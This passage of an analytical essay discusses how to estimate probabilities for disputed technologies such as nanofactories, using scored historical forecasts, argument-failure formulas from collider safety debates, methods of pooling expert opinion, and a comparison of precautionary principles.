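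An even bigger problem is how people choose the cases. Newcomb and Rutherford are famous because they were wrong, while hardly anyone remembers an expert who correctly rejected a useless invention. If experts dismissed 1,000 ideas and were wrong about ten of them, a book about those ten would make experts look hopeless even though they were right 99 per cent of the time. Collections of false alarms are similarly misleading because they leave out the warnings that proved right. These stories can help an analyst find weak points in an argument, but estimating how often experts are wrong requires studies that score large numbers of forecasts, including the dull ones.

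## Using scored forecasts as a base rate

A base rate is the share of similar cases in which something happened, such as the proportion of old technology forecasts that came true. It gives an analyst a starting point that doesn't depend on the details advocates and critics dispute. Several researchers have calculated such rates by collecting and scoring old forecasts. Their results differ widely, partly because they chose different forecasts and defined success differently.

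### What the scoring studies found

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges marked each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, with an average mark of 2 or lower.

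The judges gave some of their best marks to the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, but fewer than half of those in other fields did. Albright suggested that forecasters had a trend to follow because computers had already been improving steadily for years, but there is no such trend for nanofactories.

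Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser points out that this allows probabilities as high as 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the main list more likely than that.

Military forecasters apparently did much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale or started using it, even experimentally. The average score, with partial credit allowed, was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and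 protection.

That result probably overstates the accuracy of long-range forecasting. Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts and anything about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Armies also pay for many of the technologies they expect, which helps the forecasts come true. Some of the forecasts contradict each other. One says that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another says that laser weapons will not be available on aircraft at all, so one of the two is likely to be right however little the forecasters knew. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) gave NATO a figure of "76% or better", but that restates this result and isn't a second confirmation.

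The largest collection, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), covers economics, population and the environment as well as technology. Mullins extracted 761 assessable forecasts from 16 old reports, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the interval between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the technology forecasts, 37 per cent succeeded, but the rate was only 16 per cent for those that relied on expert opinion, almost all of which came from one 1964 RAND study.

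### Early, late or never

Most of these scores don't separate whether a technology will ever work from when it will. Albright's judges could mark a forecast "not yet" or "just wrong", but both counted as failures. Under Mullins's rule, a forecast fails even if the technology arrives much earlier than predicted.

Mullins's figures make it possible to separate the questions roughly. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 (36 per cent) came true on time, but 236 (56 per cent) described events that had happened at some point. So nearly a third of the 271 failed forecasts were wrong only about timing. The 56 per cent that happened is a lower limit on the share that was feasible, because some of the remaining events could still happen and others may have been possible but not worth the cost.

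An earlier study by a team that included Mullins, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The 2018 figures don't support the conclusion about experts. Only 19 of 58 events forecast by experts (33 per cent) had happened at all, compared with 52 of 78 (67 per cent) forecast by extending numerical trends. But this may not be a fair comparison, since many of the trend forecasts concerned things like city populations, while the experts were often predicting inventions.

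The events in the 19 expert forecasts that came true happened, on average, about six years earlier than predicted. Someone who studied only technologies that exist today would miss the 39 forecasts that had not come true and, because of this survivorship bias, conclude that experts are too cautious.

The same problem affects a claim in the forum essay *Futurism's Track Record*. The essay reports an impression that futurists are much better at judging what will be feasible than at predicting when, and that respectable opinion nearly always underestimates what will become possible. This may be right, but the impression is based partly on histories of invention, which mostly describe ideas that worked.

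### Vague wording and missing answers

Muehlhauser reviewed this research in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded. One forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. This was wrong if it meant a single vaccine against all such diseases, but if it meant vaccines against particular diseases, those already existed in 1964.

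Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Being right half the time is respectable for someone who claimed a 50 per cent chance but very bad for someone who claimed 90. Scores usually have no baseline for comparison either, so a forecaster can look impressive by predicting only the obvious.

For comparison, Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Expert opinion did slightly worse than that, and the statistical test only failed to show that any method was worse than guessing. These results don't support the report's conclusion that every method beats guessing. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, found the comparison with random guesses unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

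Unresolved forecasts make the success rate more uncertain. Mullins could not check 326 of the 761 forecasts, for lack of time or reliable information. If all of those had failed, the overall success rate would be 20 per cent, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63 per cent. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but forecasts that are hard to check may well have succeeded at a different rate from the rest. A forecast about a disputed technology is especially likely to be hard to check, because people disagree about what would count as building it.

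### Is the record good or bad?

Two writers reviewed futurists' records in 2022 and reached opposite conclusions. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them avoided selecting people for successful predictions. Arb used only their non-fiction, and Karnofsky considered only predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Karnofsky thought this was mediocre but far from hopeless, especially for casual predictions.

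The forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports that the programmer Dan Luu thought futurists had a quite bad record. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. An admirer had given Kurzweil 86 per cent for the same predictions. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly because Caplan made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones.

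Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to mark. Even people who try to use the same standard get different results. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model mark predictions from one of Asimov's articles on Arb's three-point scale. The model's marks matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that could be compared, even after Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring them closer. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein's prediction wrong when he wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Sputnik was in orbit eight years later, but ordinary people still don't travel in space.

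Karnofsky seems right that a record like Asimov's is good enough to make a forecast worth examining. Luu's lower scores are a good reason to check how a forecaster reached a prediction before accepting it. But even a 7 per cent success rate wouldn't justify treating a predicted technology as impossible.

### The dates people gave for assemblers

Molecular nanotechnology has a short record of forecasts. According to the blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would exist in about 30 years. In August 1995, *Wired* magazine published predicted dates for a molecular assembler from five panelists, including Drexler and Richard Smalley. The last column of the table applies Mullins's 30 per cent rule to each date.

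| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Counts as a success if built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | about 2016 | 2007–2025 |
| Smalley | 1995 | 2000 | 1999–2001 |
| Panel member | 1995 | 2005 | 2002–2008 |
| Panel member | 1995 | 2010 | 2006–2014 |
| Drexler | 1995 | 2015 | 2009–2021 |
| Panel member | 1995 | 2025 | 2016–2034 |

Nobody has built an assembler, so five of the six forecasts have failed. The most cautious one has also passed its date, but under this rule it stays open until 2034.

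Smalley gave the earliest date in 1995, but in 2001 he wrote that Drexler's robots would never arrive. He may have had a different machine in mind in 1995, or he may have changed his mind after looking at the chemistry. A survey of experts in 1995 would have recorded Smalley, later the field's most famous critic, as the most optimistic. An analyst who relies on a survey should ask when the experts last thought about the question and what machine they were picturing.

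Drexler did better with information technology. *Engines of Creation* also predicted that a worldwide hypertext system, much like the Web, would exist within about a decade. This fits the pattern in Albright's results and in Kott and Perconti's, but one success and one failure are weak evidence for it.

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* attributes the missed date to Drexler's assumption that some government could still run something like the Manhattan Project. The post also argues that investors and large companies were unlikely to pay for the research, because it would take too long and the profits would be hard to keep. However, the Canadian Bank Note Company's nanotechnology project was already well under way when the post was written.

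Lack of effort is a plausible explanation, but forecasters can use it to excuse almost any missed date. It is more convincing if they stated the condition in advance, as Drexler did in 2015 when he made his ten-year forecast depend on substantial investment. Kott and Perconti removed such conditions before scoring, so their method would have counted his as an unconditional forecast for 2025 that failed. This is a harsh but reasonable way to judge dates, but it ignores whether anyone made a serious attempt, which is important for judging feasibility.

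### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions). One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025, but according to the institute's 2025 follow-up, the typical superforecaster had predicted 2035 and the typical expert 2030.

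Other forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the update's most optimistic author had given only an even chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The same month, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasts have not come due, so unlike the Olympiad question, they cannot yet be scored.

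Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. Experts in the 1964 RAND study predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which was too early on most readings, while experts in 2022 were too cautious. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were about equally likely to be too early or too late. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every date for a nanofactory is too early just because the past ones were.

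### A base rate for the nanofactory

Suppose an analyst wants a starting probability that somebody will build a working nanofactory by 2056, thirty years from now. That probability depends on which past forecasts the analyst considers most similar.

| Comparison class | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Military information technology, forecast for 2020 | 87% |
| Military physical technology, forecast for 2020 | 65% |
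| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | about 45% |
| Technology forecasts in Mullins's 16 reports | 37% |
| Expert opinion in the same reports | 16% |
| Past dates for an assembler, excluding the open one | 0 of 5 |

A narrower class has more similar members but fewer cases, and when there are very few, the estimate depends mostly on the method of calculation. Taken literally, the five failed assembler dates give a probability of zero, which is absurd. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 7, or 14 per cent. But all five forecasts were about the same machine, and if they count as a single failure, the same correction gives 1 in 3.

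Choosing a class by subject is not simple either. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of a large set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. The textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that Wise's success rates for 18 areas of technology ranged from 18 per cent, for housing (22 forecasts), to 78 per cent. A nanofactory could reasonably be classed with new materials, factory automation or neither.

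The military classes seem the least suitable, because no army has been steadily developing nanofactories. The rates of 16 and 37 per cent are more relevant but probably still too high, because they come from forecasts of things that somebody expected to happen, whereas qualified experts doubt that a nanofactory can work at all. Kahn and Wiener's list of 25 less likely innovations would be a closer match, but Albright scored the other list. The best class would be technologies whose feasibility experts disputed at the time, chosen without knowing how the disputes ended, but nobody seems to have scored such a class.

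A starting figure of about 10 per cent therefore seems reasonable, with anything from 2 to 35 per cent defensible. The analyst should state that the reduction from 16 or 37 per cent to 10 is a judgement. The figure already allows for doubts about feasibility, so it replaces the first two factors in the probability chain.

If a working nanofactory had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier example, the risk by 2056 would be 0.5 per cent at the starting figure, and between 0.1 and 1.75 per cent across the range. But scored technology forecasts offer little help in estimating that 5 per cent. Wise found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of new technologies than the technologies themselves, and that experts were hardly better than anyone else at either.

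## Turning a disputed verdict into a probability

A base rate doesn't reflect what experts have said about the particular machine. Some have said it is impossible, but their arguments may contain mistakes, so the analyst should allow for that chance rather than set the probability of feasibility at zero and drop the technology from the list. The analyst should then combine the resulting estimate with the opinions of experts who disagree.

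### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientific report on a possible disaster gives only the probability of the disaster if the report's reasoning is right. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

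When an expert calls something impossible, P(X | A) is zero. Suppose a chemist argues that nanofactories cannot work. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, and a 30 per cent chance that nanofactories are feasible if it is, the probability that they are feasible is 0 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. With the earlier example's 20 per cent chance of arrival and 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the risk is 3 in 10,000, about a third of the undisputed danger in that example.

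The 30 per cent should be the analyst's estimate without the chemist's argument. The starting figure of about 10 per cent from past forecasts was for a working nanofactory by 2056, so the figure for feasibility at any date should be higher.

Sometimes the analyst already knows that an argument fails. Smalley's "fingers" objections applied to a different machine, so P(not A) is close to 1 for the nanofactory, and the objections should hardly change the estimate. His doubt about the number of reliable reactions is a separate argument and needs its own figures.

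### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors in the theory, meaning the general science behind an argument; in the model, meaning the way someone has applied that science to the case; and in the calculation. An argument is sound only if it avoids all of them:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

If these probabilities are 99, 92 and 99 per cent, the argument has about a 90 per cent chance of being sound, as in the chemist's case.

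Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a flaw in its theory. He calculated the age from the flow of heat, and nobody yet knew that radioactivity also warms the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, is an example of a model error. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They understood the nuclear physics involved and knew that a mistake could be deadly, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

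Cherwell's dismissal of the V-2 and Newcomb's of the aeroplane were also model errors, because neither man had modelled the machine that people later built. So when an expert calls a technology impossible, it makes sense to check most carefully whether the expert has considered the design its advocates propose.

There is no good general figure for how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted. An argument that a machine is impossible has to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet, so a 10 per cent chance that it fails does not seem too high.

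### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. A negatively charged strangelet would attract atomic nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that known physics "firmly excluded" such disasters.

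Other physicists looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, some with at least as much energy as RHIC's collisions, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet made this way would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, whereas a collider might make a slow one that survived.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet almost head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in star-forming gas and later make the stars explode. They calculated from the observed number of exploding stars that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

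According to Ord and colleagues, this argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the published limit. This is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the Earth is destroyed. If a failed argument meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, the resulting risk would be 3 × 10⁻⁹, still above the limit.

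In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for particle colliders. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year. The reassuring conclusion still held, but the correction came five years after RHIC started running.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found that physicists had also misdescribed their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would produce one expected disaster in that time. An early version of the safety review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as a comfortable margin. The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Kent corrected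 his own paper in 2015 because it had doubled one of the review's figures.

Kent also stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates. If current theory is right, the true risk is zero. But the limit alone isn't very reassuring, since a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, with six billion people alive, allows up to 120 expected deaths. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had already pointed out that establishing a very small limit requires at least equal confidence in every assumption behind it.

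### Adding independent arguments

Since any argument may be flawed, it helps to have several that are unlikely to fail together. If two arguments against the nanofactory each have a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, independently of each other, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent. Suppose the nanofactory has a 30 per cent chance of being feasible if every argument against it is unsound. Its probability of feasibility is then 3 per cent with one argument and 0.3 per cent with both. But if the second argument is unsound half the time when the first is, the probability with both is 1.5 per cent.

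Ord and colleagues use *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) as their example of good practice. Some theories with extra dimensions of space suggested that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, could make microscopic black holes. The standard reason not to worry is that such black holes should evaporate almost at once. Giddings and Mangano examined what would happen if they did not.

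Stable black holes made at the LHC would usually start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Because both have survived, the LHC's black holes could be dangerous only if they lost their charge. But this would rely on quantum principles much like those that make black holes evaporate, so it would be odd for them to lose their charge without also evaporating.

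Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this odd situation was real. How fast a black hole grew would depend on the distance at which the extra dimensions stopped affecting gravity. If this was less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerously large. If it was more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed very dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no distance at which the LHC would be dangerous.

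This structure is stronger than three arguments that all depend on the same premise. If the quantum principles are wrong and black holes therefore do not evaporate, they probably keep their charge, and then the evidence from cosmic rays applies. Other combinations of arguments are weaker than they look. Kent warns, for example, that the theoretical and observational arguments about strangelets are not independent, since the observational limits also rely on theory.

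New machines can also need new calculations. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the calculation for a proposed collider with much higher energy and ruled out the production of stable charged black holes.

Counting critics overstates the independent support for the case against nanofactories. The Royal Society's working group relied partly on Smalley's "fingers" objections, so its verdict adds little to his. Moriarty's doubts about materials and Jones's about the route from soft to hard machines are more independent, but neither man claimed that every nanofactory was impossible.

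### The hardest number to estimate

The weakest part of the formula is P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the LHC. In their example, society accepts up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

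A critic could object that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. That seems right, but it also means the guess should depend on how plausible the proposed mechanism is. A strangelet disaster requires strange matter to be stable, some of it to be negatively charged and a collider to be able to make it. If a flaw in the safety argument left each of these with an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000.

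The same difficulty arose at Los Alamos in the 1940s, when physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the resulting report, which Kent describes as a fairly definitive refutation. But they acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of this possible error in their model.

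In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large".

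The formula gives Compton's figure of three in a million if the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent and the chance of ignition given a flaw is 0.03 per cent. It gives the same figure for 0.01 per cent and 3 per cent, and nobody had evidence for either pair. Bethe thought the analysis was definitive and that no probability was meaningful. The report expressed less certainty, and Castle Bravo later showed that a Los Alamos model could miss an important reaction.

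For a disputed technology, the guess has more to go on. There is no record of planets that colliders have destroyed, but there are records of machines that people built after experts had dismissed them. The answer still varies a great deal:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | If feasibility would then be 10% | If 30% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
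| 50% | 5% | 15% | 30% |

### Three ways to combine experts

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 that a nanofactory is feasible. The analyst may want to combine these into a single figure, called a pooled probability. The simplest methods are to take the mean or the median.

A third method averages the experts' odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.5 becomes 1. The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. Here the product is about 0.0043 and its fifth root about 0.34, which gives 0.34 ÷ 1.34, or 25 per cent. The table also gives the result if the most sceptical expert says 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

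| Method | Lowest answer 0.01 | Lowest answer 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36% | 36% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 12% |

The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the mean of the experts' probabilities. This is the right method if one expert is reliable, the others add no information and the analyst cannot tell which expert is the reliable one. The mean also limits the effect of one bad answer. If the analyst averages log odds instead, a single extreme answer can move the pooled probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero, whatever the other experts say.

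In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) give another reason to prefer the mean. Unless all the experts agree, the mean has a lower squared error than an expert chosen at random would have on average. If nanofactories are feasible, the five experts' squared errors average 0.51, while their mean has a squared error of 0.41. If nanofactories are not feasible, the figures are 0.23 and 0.13.

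But the mean can be absurd when most people know the answer. A reader of the forum essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain. Another reader imagines ten people estimating the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine give tiny odds because the sequence is long. The tenth, who has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus, says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same in both examples, so the analyst needs to know how people reached them.

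The odds method makes most sense when experts start from similar assumptions and have good reasons for extreme answers. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that when experts share starting probabilities, the odds method can match what a rational person would conclude from their opinions, while the mean can do so only in trivial cases. Another reader of the essay reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, both the odds method and the median regularly beat the mean on yes-or-no questions. However, people who judge whether an unbuilt machine is feasible get hardly any answers to learn from, unlike Metaculus forecasters, who get many.

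The median is a reasonable choice when the analyst suspects careless answers at both ends of the range. But it does not reflect how far away the other answers are, so it would stay at 30 per cent even if the two sceptics had proofs.

The mean seems the best default for ranking disputed technologies, because very small probabilities are hard to justify when the argument for them could be flawed. If a nanofactory would have a 30 per cent chance of being feasible without the sceptic's argument, an answer of 0.0001 is justified only if the chance that the argument is flawed is less than 1 in 3,000. The analyst should ask whether the sceptic has allowed for this. If not, the figure might rise to 3 per cent, as in the chemist's case. The mean of the five answers would then be 37 per cent and the odds method would give 30 per cent, so the choice of method would matter much less.

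Pooling each expert's final answer is also safer than pooling the factors separately. Suppose one expert gives a 90 per cent chance that a technology is feasible and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives if feasible, while another gives 10 per cent for both. Their probabilities of arrival are 45 and 1 per cent, which average 23 per cent. Averaging the factors first gives 50 per cent × 30 per cent, or 15 per cent. The second method combines one expert's view of feasibility with another's view of timing, though the two may have had different machines in mind.

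### Experts who are not independent

If every expert says 25 per cent, all three methods give 25 per cent, which may be too high. Suppose five experts began at 50 per cent and each found separate evidence that lowered their estimate to 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the odds and reach 1 to 243, or about 0.4 per cent. But if all five had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence and the answer would still be 25 per cent. The analyst therefore has to find out what the experts based their opinions on.

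One approach is to group experts by the argument they rely on, average within each group, and then average the group results. Suppose the three lowest answers in the example, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, all rest on one objection, and the two highest both rest on Drexler's calculations. The group averages are 14 and 70 per cent, and their mean is 42 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when each expert counts equally.

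The choice of experts can matter more than the method. If the analyst interviews two more advocates who both say 90 per cent, the mean rises from 36 to 52 per cent, the median from 30 to 50, and the odds-method estimate from 25 to 46.

People on both sides of a dispute also select themselves. Someone who finds nanofactories plausible is more likely to spend years studying them than someone who thinks them impossible, so the people who know the proposal best are disproportionately its supporters. The sceptics who speak up are not typical either, since most scientists who doubt an idea never write about it.

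*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts on catastrophic risk. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating future AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least worried experts knew least about the arguments for concern, and the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments made people worry or worried people went looking for arguments.

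The sample was also self-selected. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. If each cluster shares a few basic assumptions, the 111 answers provide much less evidence than 111 independent answers would.

### A range or a single number

A pooled probability of 36 per cent doesn't show that one expert said 90 and another said 1. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an alternative in which the group reports a set of probabilities, either the five answers themselves or the whole interval from 1 to 90 per cent. This keeps the disagreement visible and doesn't commit anyone to a compromise that none of the experts believes. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the opinions before or after everyone learns new evidence, which is not generally true of the mean.

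However, one person can make the interval almost useless. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an extremist who stretches it to [0.01, 0.99], and there is no settled way to give that person less weight. A range is more informative if its ends come from arguments the analyst has checked rather than from the most extreme people who happened to reply.

Standard decision theory also needs a single probability to calculate which option is best. In the earlier example, the nanofactory outranks a danger of 1 in 1,000 only if the probability that it is feasible is above 10 per cent. A range of 1 to 90 per cent does not settle which ranks higher. But an analyst who ranks one above the other is still acting as if the probability is either above or below 10 per cent.

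*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1 per cent chance, and against it at odds that imply 10 per cent, but would refuse any bet in between. Refusing can be sensible, because whoever offers the bet may know more about the event. A funder dividing a budget faces no such opponent and has to spend the money somehow. The essay suggests averaging the probabilities in the interval, which gives about 5.5 per cent if they all seem equally reasonable.

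It therefore seems best to rank by a single number and report a range beside it. If the whole range lies on one side of the 10 per cent threshold, the experts' disagreement does not affect the order of the list. If the range crosses the threshold, as it does here, the analyst should say that the order depends on whose argument is right.

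## Choosing a precautionary rule

The range of probabilities for a disputed technology is often too wide to determine its place on a list, so some people would instead apply a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires action against serious harm before the science is settled. Most precautionary principles are tests for deciding whether to act on a single danger. Applying one to a whole list separates the dangers that warrant action from those that don't, but doesn't rank the dangers within either group. If acting on all the dangers that warrant it would cost more than the budget, the funder still has to choose between them.

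### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each has a damage condition, which describes the kind of harm that matters, and a knowledge condition, which sets how strong the evidence must be that an activity could cause that harm. If an activity meets both conditions, people should apply a remedy.

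The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes both and describes a narrower rule by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, by Beyleveld and Brownsword, quotes a rule for worst cases from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends a "catastrophic harm" version. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, by Boyer-Kassem (2017), quotes a version that the philosopher Daniel Steel considered. The strictest version is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and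 colleagues (2014).

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | No full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponents |
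| Gardiner, 2006 | Outcomes that people can hardly accept | Probabilities unknown or very unreliable, but outcomes realistic | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome |
| Sunstein, 2007 | One option's worst case much worse than another's | Uncertainty about probabilities | Eliminate the worst case unless that is extraordinarily burdensome |
| Taleb and colleagues, 2014 | Irreversible ruin on a global scale | No near-certainty of safety | Do not take the risk |
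| Steel, 2015 | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or restrict the activity, in proportion to the threat |

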